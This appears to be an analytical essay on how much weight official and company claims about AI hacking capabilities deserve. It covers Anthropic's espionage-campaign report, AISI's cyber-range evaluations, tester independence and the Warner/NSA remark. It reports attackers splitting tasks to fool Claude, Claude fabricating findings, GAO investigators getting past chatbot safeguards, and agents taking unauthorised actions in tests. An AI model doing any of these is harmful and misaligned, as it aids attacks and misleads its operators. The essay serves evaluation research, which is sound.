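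The attackers chose the targets, told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted data by intelligence value. At certain points it stopped for a person to approve the next step. It also exaggerated its findings and made some up, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, and banned the accounts.

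Anthropic's full report and its shorter web page describe the hacking campaign differently. In the report, Anthropic states as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but on the web page it says it has "high confidence" in this assessment. In the report, it also estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of Claude's requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. On the web page, it applies the same figure to "the campaign". The report's wording is safer because it allows for the work that people did beforehand. Klein said that people built the software that directed Claude and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

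For one day, the web page also mistakenly gave a request rate that was hundreds of times too high. Anthropic wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this on 14 November to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Security researchers complained mostly about what Anthropic had left out of its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that it had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files that let defenders search their own records for the same attacker. He added that existing tools could already detect the techniques in the report. The Stack quoted a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often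 people had stepped in, or how reliable the results were.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic did nothing for defenders, but it doesn't help the public check the claim, because only those recipients could search their logs for the indicators. If Anthropic had published them, a bank in Singapore or a university laboratory could have searched its own logs and reported what it found, and each match would have been evidence that didn't come from Anthropic.

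Klein also explained why the company blamed China. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest of these points, but outsiders can't examine it. The working hours are weaker evidence, since a careful impostor could keep them too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. That is possible, but they may also have chosen the model because it worked well.

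American legislators took up the claim within two weeks. On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. The letter cited "recent disclosures by Anthropic" and "public reporting" that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to automate "substantial portions" of a campaign. Unlike Gabbard, the committee named the company, and its "substantial portions" is more cautious than 80 to 90%. But citing public reporting suggests a second source, and the press may not have been one. CyberScoop took its account of what the hackers did from Anthropic's report and from Klein, then asked outside experts what they thought of it.

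Some press coverage soon dropped Anthropic's hedges. Anthropic had written that it believed this was the first documented case of a large cyber attack "without substantial human intervention". Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) described it as "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack", omitting that this was Anthropic's belief and that the claim was about large attacks. A second article in CyberScoop was more careful and called the campaign "likely-Chinese".

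Inviting Amodei was a sensible way to get answers to questions like Easterly's, but his answers could not confirm the earlier claims because they would come from the same source.

No agency appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence. Anthropic says that it "coordinated with authorities", so officials may well have seen the logs and may have matched them with intelligence on the group. Gabbard's testimony is weak evidence that the agencies couldn't confirm it. By March 2026, the espionage campaign was more famous than the extortion case and fitted her subject better, since it supposedly involved a foreign state, but she cited the extortion case. The agencies might equally have confirmed the espionage campaign and kept quiet to protect a source or avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

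### Six signatures on one warning

There is no company report to compare with the joint warning of 22 June 2026. The three-page warning, Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), names no AI model, developer, test or incident. The agencies write that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform both attack and defence, but don't say who anticipates this or why. A later line made the news: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

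It is hard to tell what the agencies expect to happen within months. The line follows a sentence about AI transforming offensive and defensive capabilities, so it could mean that the transformation will be complete by then or only that it will have begun. On the last page, they make a much weaker claim that is hard to dispute, that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly wrote in its headline that AI-powered attacks "may be just months away", but that can't be what the agencies meant, because they also wrote that adversaries were already using AI.

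The agencies may have had good evidence. By June, AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, and the American government had just restricted exports of two newer models. The text is also an appeal to company directors, most of whom would not read a technical annex. The agencies ask them to disconnect systems that needn't be online, install security updates faster, replace old software, limit who has access and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies admit that this advice isn't new, and it would be good advice even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, so the warning can be worth following without being much evidence about AI.

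Six officials from five countries signed the joint statement: the heads of the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres, the acting director of CISA and the NSA's director of cyber security. By signing, they agreed to its wording, but they need not each have investigated the matter. The agencies say they share information on cyber threats closely, so one country's evidence may have persuaded the other four.

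Suppose a reader gives the claim a 20% chance of being true and thinks the statement, like the endorsement in the earlier example, deserves a likelihood ratio of 2. Counting the statement once raises the chance to 33%. Counting it six times makes the ratio 2⁶, or 64, and raises the chance to 94%.

The extra signatures could still add some evidence if the signatories checked the draft. Suppose one agency wrote it, and each of the other five would have refused to sign a false claim 20% of the time and a true one 5% of the time. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. All five together have a ratio of about 2.4, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 33% to 54%. Even that is too high, because it assumes the five would miss errors independently, and agencies that have read the same intelligence will tend to miss the same ones. The statement is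 best treated as one report that other agencies may have checked.

### A letter with a test behind it

An official statement can name its sources briefly. Two British ministers did so in April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They named the model, its developer and the body that had tested it, AISI, which they said had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed".

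A reader of this letter knows that a government body ran a test, and can look for its results. The letter therefore adds something to Anthropic's announcement, but nothing for anyone who has read AISI's own publication. The next section covers how independent such tests are of the company.

The ministers also changed AISI's estimate when they repeated it. They wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The ministers did not mention task length, and a model that can finish a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Small differences in doubling time also matter a lot over a year. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with nearly sixfold for 4.7 months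 and less than threefold for eight months.

Six days later, the communications regulator Ofcom passed the finding on to companies that run essential services. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, wrote that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model it had assessed. A company might spend much more on security if it read "substantially" instead of "incrementally". The two letters may not describe the same thing, since exploiting vulnerabilities is only one part of cyber offence. But Black linked to AISI's evaluation, so her readers could settle the matter in a few minutes, which nobody can do with Gabbard's example.

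One claim in these letters, that the danger goes beyond Anthropic, rests on weaker evidence. The ministers cited OpenAI's announcement the night before that it was expanding a scheme to give trusted users access to its cyber tools. That showed what OpenAI was offering, and it involved no government test. Six days after the announcement, Black wrote that the ministers "make clear" that the problem goes beyond one company, without mentioning OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but Black credited ministers with a claim that rested on a company's announcement about its own product.

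### The footnotes that the public doesn't see

American intelligence agencies have a sourcing rule that should prevent much of this. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The note should point to "the most original source" that has the information in usable form. If a newspaper reports what Anthropic published, the analyst should cite Anthropic. FAS's archive dates the current version of the directive to January 2015.

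ICD 203 requires analysts to describe a source's quality and motives, which they can do in the text or in this note. ODNI also strongly encourages them to add a summary of all their sources, including which ones meaningfully corroborate each other. An analyst writing that summary for the claims about mobile laboratories would have found it hard to present Curveball as several sources.

If Gabbard's example came from an intelligence report covered by this rule, the internal version should have an endnote naming the source. If the source was Anthropic, the note or the text should also mention the company's commercial interest. A senator with clearance could read this and judge the example accordingly.

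The public can't see the sources, because under the directive "sourcing information will be removed prior to publication" when agencies prepare an analytic report for public release. The directive also covers only the kinds of report that each agency lists. Those lists are unlikely to include speeches and joint appeals to business, and the directive doesn't bind legislators, regulators or foreign governments.

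Removing the notes makes sense when a source is an intercepted call or an agent whose life is at risk, but less so when it is a report on a company's website. The agencies could answer that citing only their public sources would let a foreign intelligence service see which judgements had no citation and guess that those came from secrets. That is a fair point about a long assessment of, say, Russian missiles, but it is less persuasive for a single illustrative example, where the words "as Anthropic reported last year" would have done no harm if that was the source. Agencies must keep the full version with its sources on file, so an inspector or a congressional committee could find out where an example came from.

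Other governments publish more. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025-2027* has a section on its evidence, which includes classified and unclassified reporting, the agency's experience defending government networks and its parent agency's foreign intelligence. The analysts say they stopped adding information on 4 September 2025, and they use footnotes throughout. They often write "according to open-source reporting" when a claim isn't theirs. By the agency's own count, the ransomware incidents it knew of grew by an average of 26% a year from 2021 to 2024, though the analysts warn that victims don't report them all.

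The Canadian centre doesn't source everything in its report. It judges that some cybercriminals will "almost certainly" adopt AI to find victims and make up for a lack of skill, and readers must take part of that on trust. But readers can tell the agency's own count of incidents from a story it found in the press. Rajiv Gupta, the centre's head, introduced the report and also signed the Five Eyes warning, so a general inability to publish sources can't explain the lack of them in the warning.

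### Signs of repetition

A shared mistake is especially useful evidence of repetition if the company later corrected it, because it shows when the copying began. Anyone who says that Claude made thousands of requests per second almost certainly got the number, perhaps indirectly, from the version of the web page from before 14 November 2025. Names can also be evidence of repetition. Anthropic calls the extortionist GTG-2002 and the espionage group GTG-1002. Intelligence agencies and security companies have their own names for the hackers they track, so an official who uses only Anthropic's label probably has no separate file on the group.

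An easier check is whether an official statement contains any fact that the company's report lacks. Investigators who have worked with the victims usually know things that a developer can't, such as how long a hospital's systems were down or whether anyone paid the ransom. The NCSC's warning of November 2026 about AI-assisted attacks included such details because victims had reported to the agency. When every fact in a statement also appears in an earlier company report, the report is probably the source. Agencies sometimes hold back details to protect victims or a criminal case, so a lack of new facts is weaker evidence than a shared mistake.

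Wording can also hint at where a claim came from. Officials who ran a test can easily write "we tested", so phrases that don't say who did something, like "are anticipated to" or "reporting indicates", should make a reader ask who did the anticipating or reporting. A claim that gets more certain each time someone repeats it is also suspicious. Officials may have found new evidence, but if so, they can usually at least say that they did.

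The timing and precision of an official statement can mislead readers about whether it only repeats a company's claims. A statement that comes out days after a company's announcement may still draw on other evidence. British ministers wrote within about a week of Anthropic's announcement and had a test to cite. A precise allegation, in turn, may still rest on company data. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, from American models in order to copy them. That figure could easily have come from the American developers' own logs.

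Disagreement with a company is the strongest sign that officials aren't just repeating its claims. If they correct the company's numbers, find that its model did worse than the company said, or describe an attack that its staff missed, they must have looked at something other than the company's report.

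## How independent are government tests of a company's model?

Officials who test a model themselves can find that its developer was wrong, so their agreement with the developer counts as some evidence. But only the developer can give them a model it hasn't released. The developer may also choose which version they test, how long they can use it and whether they get the next one. AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case for examining how much a government tester controls.

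### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI had tested it before release and published the results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a computer system and the model must find and exploit a weakness to reach it. Each challenge tests a specific skill in isolation. AISI grades the challenges by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete one at expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

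A real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

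Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

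Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task, but give only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Describing a model as the "first to finish" can also make a modest improvement look like a leap. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60% of the time. The rise from 16 steps to 22 is a better measure of how much Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models.

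AISI itself stated the main limits of its test. The range had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

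### Comparing the results with Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's most striking claim was that in a few weeks it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. It gave technical details for only some of the flaws that software makers had already patched. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks had concerned them most.

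AISI's results support the claim about complete attacks, because Mythos Preview carried out a long attack without human help on a network that Anthropic hadn't designed. AISI also found it well ahead of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had found the same on CyberGym, a set of tasks based on flaws in real software, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

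AISI described the size of the advance in slightly more restrained terms than the company did. Cheng and colleagues called the model's ability to develop attacks a "step-change", while AISI called the model "a step up" and added that cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

AISI didn't check Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws. Its staff had planted a route through The Last Ones, and it is easier to arrange for a model to find a planted weakness than one that a browser's own engineers have missed for years. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox are better evidence for Anthropic's claim. AISI also didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the model from the public. After reading the evaluation, readers should be much more confident that Mythos Preview can carry out a long attack. They should be only slightly more confident in Anthropic's other claims, because a developer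 that was right about one thing is somewhat more likely to be right about the rest.

When British ministers warned in April that the danger went beyond Anthropic, they relied on an announcement by OpenAI. About two weeks later, on 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. That doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 was better, because the gap is smaller than the one between AISI's two published figures for Mythos, 73% and 68.6%. But the result is good evidence that the models were close, and it meant that a government test now supported the ministers' claim.

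### A harder network

AISI had promised in April to build ranges with better defences. It published the results from its hardest range on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

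*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The models got an objective and no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

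This removes part of the doubt that AISI expressed in April. The range now had some defensive tools, because its machines ran automated protection, but it still had no security team and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old clutter that most organisations have. "Every completed run" also leaves out runs that didn't finish, which a success rate would have to account for.

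AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This makes the result somewhat less impressive, but the disclosure is a good sign about AISI, since it had little to gain from reporting an error that outsiders might never have found.

The results cover only OpenAI's models. AISI said it expected to test models from other developers in future, which depends on getting them.

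### Who controls the test

"Independent" can mean several things in AI testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the testers can choose their methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. A tester that can publish freely this year would still fail the definition if it might have no models to test next year.

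Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over a test. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. They count a tester as having infrastructure authority only if nobody else can withdraw these resources at will while the funding lasts.

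They applied this framework to twelve African projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. Testers who designed an evaluation but didn't control its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and became co-authors of the report, but Britain and Singapore led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The EU's AI Office did the reverse and ran tests that others had designed. The researchers relied on published documents, so they may have missed informal arrangements. The distinction between designing a test and controlling its infrastructure is useful for richer countries too. Britain had more control than Kenya in that exercise, but it still needs someone else's permission to test an unreleased American model.

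Applied to the Mythos evaluation, the distinction gives a mixed picture.

| Decision | Who made it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Anthropic supplied the model | A newer version did better |
| Tasks and scoring | AISI | Anthropic couldn't choose tasks that suited its model |
| Computing budget | AISI | The model was still improving at the limit |
| Safeguards on or off | AISI doesn't say | Refusals can hide ability |
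| Publication | AISI published, but doesn't say whether Anthropic saw a draft | A developer might delay or soften a report |
| Access to later models | Anthropic | AISI can't test what it doesn't have |

A government test result applies to the version that officials tested, and a product with the same name may be stronger or weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and also has a "helpful only" version without safeguards. After its first report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI later reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Luck may explain part of that improvement. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the newer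 version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it probably was better.

AISI tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure the models' ability, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. CyberScoop reported that developers had given the British government models stripped of guardrails, prototypes of safeguard systems, and access to internal safety monitors.

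Testers also need enough time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites complaints that developers have demanded "razor-thin" deadlines and limited what outside evaluators could learn about their models. Rushed tests are more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them.

### What if the developer can block a report?

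The harm from a veto over publication depends on how the developer uses it. In the worked example, the agency's test had a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, so a pass raised the reader's probability from 43% to 86%.

Suppose the developer wants the claim confirmed and can suppress a failure. If there was only one test and the agency reports a pass, the reader should still put the claim's probability at 86%, since the developer would have allowed that report anyway. If the model fails, a reader who knew about the test could infer the failure from the lack of a report and lower that probability to 14%, but most readers won't know there was a test, so they lose that information.

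The developer gains much more if it can arrange several tests and let only a success become public. With three separate tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 3.7, so the reader's confidence in the claim should be 73% instead of 86%. Sending three versions of a model, or approaching three governments, could have the same effect. These numbers are again invented, and I know of no evidence that a developer has done this to AISI. An agency could rule it out by announcing each test before it starts and publishing every result.

 

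### When a developer withholds a model

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK's AISI, according to a Financial Times report covered in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic gave no public explanation.

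The timing looks bad because AISI had reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took unauthorised actions during its tests. A developer that cuts off a tester after an embarrassing report gives every other tester a reason to be lenient. Adan and colleagues say this pressure works without an explicit threat, because testers who depend on a company know what they could lose.

There are more innocent explanations. After the August incident in its own testing environment, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations. A company might reasonably hesitate to send its best hacking model to a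 laboratory still repairing its security. But this doesn't explain everything, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

British officials reportedly feared that American companies were going along with a protectionist administration. That is possible too, although AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 while the American government restricted it to selected American organisations. One withheld model is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

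AISI still appears willing to publish unwelcome findings. It published the August incident although the report embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, and its December results weren't reassuring either. The more immediate problem is that AISI can't correct a developer's claims about a model it hasn't seen. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, American access doesn't fully make up for the loss of British access.

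### Voluntary access and paid auditors

British testing depends on developers volunteering their models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute that relies on this "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A legal duty would stop developers from withholding models they sell in Britain from testing, but it would be harder to enforce against an American company that kept its model in the United States.

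American testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary too, but the government can pressure companies in other ways. According to ITPro, Anthropic offered the American government expanded early access to resolve the dispute over the June export controls. Such pressure makes the tests harder to avoid, but it also gives the company a reason to please the government that runs them.

Europe's experience suggests that a government without much leverage can expect to test models late. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, when Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. Even if ENISA ran an excellent test, its published result could describe a model that was no longer Anthropic's latest.

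Private auditors may fill some of the gap. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to outside audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised the same month to "embed" independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. An embedded evaluator could see things AISI can't, such as training records and models the company uses only internally. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun, and they worry that evaluators who work in a company's offices and on its terms will come to see the job as the company does.

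An auditor whom a company pays can lose the contract by being too strict, whereas Anthropic can't dismiss AISI's staff. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in how the evaluation market develops, but accountants have long faced the same conflict, so the concern doesn't depend on who raises it.

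From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. California passed a scheme in September 2026 for approving verification organisations, but developers don't have to use one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

Even under these rules, an official who cites an audit that a company commissioned is giving an endorsement at best.

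### Testing chatbots without asking

Officials can test a product that anyone can use without the developer's help. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did such testing in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. It released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

GAO picked the four most-used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After talking to experts, it chose two attack scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other the electricity grid, and randomly assigned each chatbot to one. Its investigators then posed as ordinary users. They triggered safeguards on all four chatbots, such as refused requests or suspended accounts, but got round them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO judged the plans viable after doing its own research and surveillance and consulting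 specialists.

The companies had no part in choosing the scenarios or running the tests. They also could not choose a special version of the model or refuse to take part, so GAO had more freedom than AISI in this respect. GAO also tested the safeguards that customers encounter, which AISI deliberately left out of its Zero Energy test. GAO interviewed company officials, shared its findings with the companies on request and printed their comments in the report. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

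According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO ran the experiment once with each chatbot and didn't disclose which one produced which result, so readers can't use the report to compare the safety of Claude and Grok. GAO's success with all four chatbots is still informative. If each chatbot had resisted such an effort 80% of the time, all four would have failed to resist only about once in 600 repetitions of the experiment. But one run could include many attempts to get past a refusal, so the result applies to persistent users, not casual ones.

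It is also unclear how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that saving would ideally involve a second group of investigators working on the same scenarios with only a search engine, and GAO doesn't mention one in its summary. The tests are strong evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 could be beaten, but weaker evidence about how much more dangerous a chatbot would make an attacker.

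### The citation loop

Even a well-designed government test can mislead readers who count its results more than once. Anthropic wrote in its system card of 7 April that it had given Mythos Preview to outside groups, "including government organizations", and had "incorporated the results of this testing into our overall risk assessment". That passage didn't name the organisations, but AISI was probably one of them, since it tested the model before release. Someone who reads both the system card and AISI's published evaluation may therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

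Several statements about a model's dangers may each be accurate and still rest on a single test. For example, a developer warns about its model and gives the model to a government institute, which tests it and confirms part of the warning. Ministers cite the institute, and a regulator cites the ministers. The developer can then cite all of them as outside confirmation in its risk assessment, and the next official who cites that assessment is partly citing the government's own test.

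In the worked example, a reader who saw the agency's test again in the developer's next system card and mistook it for a second test would raise their estimate from 86% to 98%.

People can also overstate a test's findings when they repeat them. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network. If a developer shortens this to "the British government has confirmed our model's cyber capabilities", readers may think that AISI also checked the thousands of flaws in browsers and operating systems, which it did not.

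Developers are right to cite outside tests and would deserve criticism for ignoring them. AISI can also object if a company misstates the institute's results. Each citation should name the test, the version and the finding, so that readers can recognise results they have already seen.

Joint publications need the same care. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), issued in July, is a shared assessment of a Chinese model by AISI and CAISI. A reader who found it on both institutes' websites would have found only one assessment. When AISI published the Zero Energy results in December, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC had helped review the Zero Energy network, so it was well placed to judge what the results meant. Its advice adds an expert opinion about the test, but it isn't a second measurement of the models.

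## What weight can an official claim carry when its evidence is secret?

Anyone who doubts AISI's assessment of Mythos Preview can look up how many attempts the model made and which defences the simulated network lacked. Intelligence agencies often release a conclusion without these details, or say nothing publicly and leave others to describe the conclusion. Readers then have to decide whether to trust the people who vouch for the evidence, and sometimes also the people who relay their claims.

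### How a senator's remark became an NSA confirmation

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

Warner was arguing for stricter testing of AI models. *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, an unsigned Virtual Uncle blog post, has the fullest version of his remark. In it, Warner adds "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on voluntary tests when the next chief executive might be less ethical. The first public version of the claim was therefore second-hand, and it came from a politician using it to support a policy. Rudd may have used exactly those words, or Warner may have condensed a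 longer briefing into one sentence.

The Economist quoted Warner accurately in a 14 June article. About a week later, the quotation spread on social media as "NSA confirms a breach", and some users believed that Mythos had hacked the agency, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* pointed out that the NSA had made no official statement.

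Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said on X on 21 June that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". Tom's Hardware reported this informed guess as a fact about the exercise and described the other tools as "defensive".

Another mistake was to place Warner's remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing, as Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* did. He spoke at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, which the committee's Democrats described in *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). The Economist introduced Warner by his Intelligence Committee post, so the mistake is easy to make. But it makes the remark sound more authoritative,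 because readers might imagine him speaking to colleagues who had seen the evidence and could correct him.

### What the unnamed official added

On 23 June, a US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic had teamed up with intelligence agencies to test Mythos through Project Glasswing, the company's early-access scheme. The model identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

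Finding a flaw is very different from exploiting it. An ordinary scanner can list hundreds of outdated programs on a network in minutes, but perhaps only a few would let an attacker in. To break in, an attacker has to turn a flaw into a working attack and get past any other defences.

The official clearly knew more than Warner had said in public, because the official described the role of Project Glasswing and corrected the senator on an important point. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the exercise took place and that Mythos found something quickly. Warner and the official also had opposite reasons to distort the story. Warner wanted mandatory testing and gained from an alarming story, while an official might want to spare the government the embarrassment of having its secret networks compromised in an afternoon. The speed is the most reliable part because they agree on it.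 But they were apparently describing the same exercise, so their agreement shouldn't count as two tests.

The stronger version of the claim kept circulating after the correction. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) under a line that began "NSA chief says" and continued with Warner's words, without mentioning Warner. The summary of *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* (Fadilpašić, 2026) stated that the US government had "confirmed what the community already knows", although the confirmation came from one unnamed person. By contrast, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the account rested on a single unnamed official and that nobody claimed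 an outside intrusion.

### What outsiders still don't know

The public accounts leave out nearly everything AISI published about its own tests. Each missing detail could make the result much more or much less impressive.

| Unknown | More impressive if | Less impressive if |
|---|---|---|
| The systems | They were well-maintained networks in daily use | They were neglected networks or simplified copies |
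| Number of systems | Testers tried a large, typical sample | Testers picked a few easy targets |
| Starting access | Mythos began outside the network | Testers put it inside with a valid account |
| Human help | It worked alone | Experts chose its targets and corrected its mistakes |
| Meaning of "broke into" | It took control or read secret files | It listed possible flaws |
| Comparison | Skilled people without it needed weeks | They would also have needed hours |
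| Model version | It was an early version | It was the newest, with every safeguard off |

Starting access matters especially for secret networks because agencies keep them apart from the internet, so a foreign spy would first need an insider or a tampered device to reach them. If the testers connected Mythos to the network themselves, they skipped what may be the hardest part of a real attack. Constantin writes that the agencies ran the model against their own classified environments, which suggests that they did connect it themselves. Virtual Uncle says the environments were replicas, but cites no evidence.

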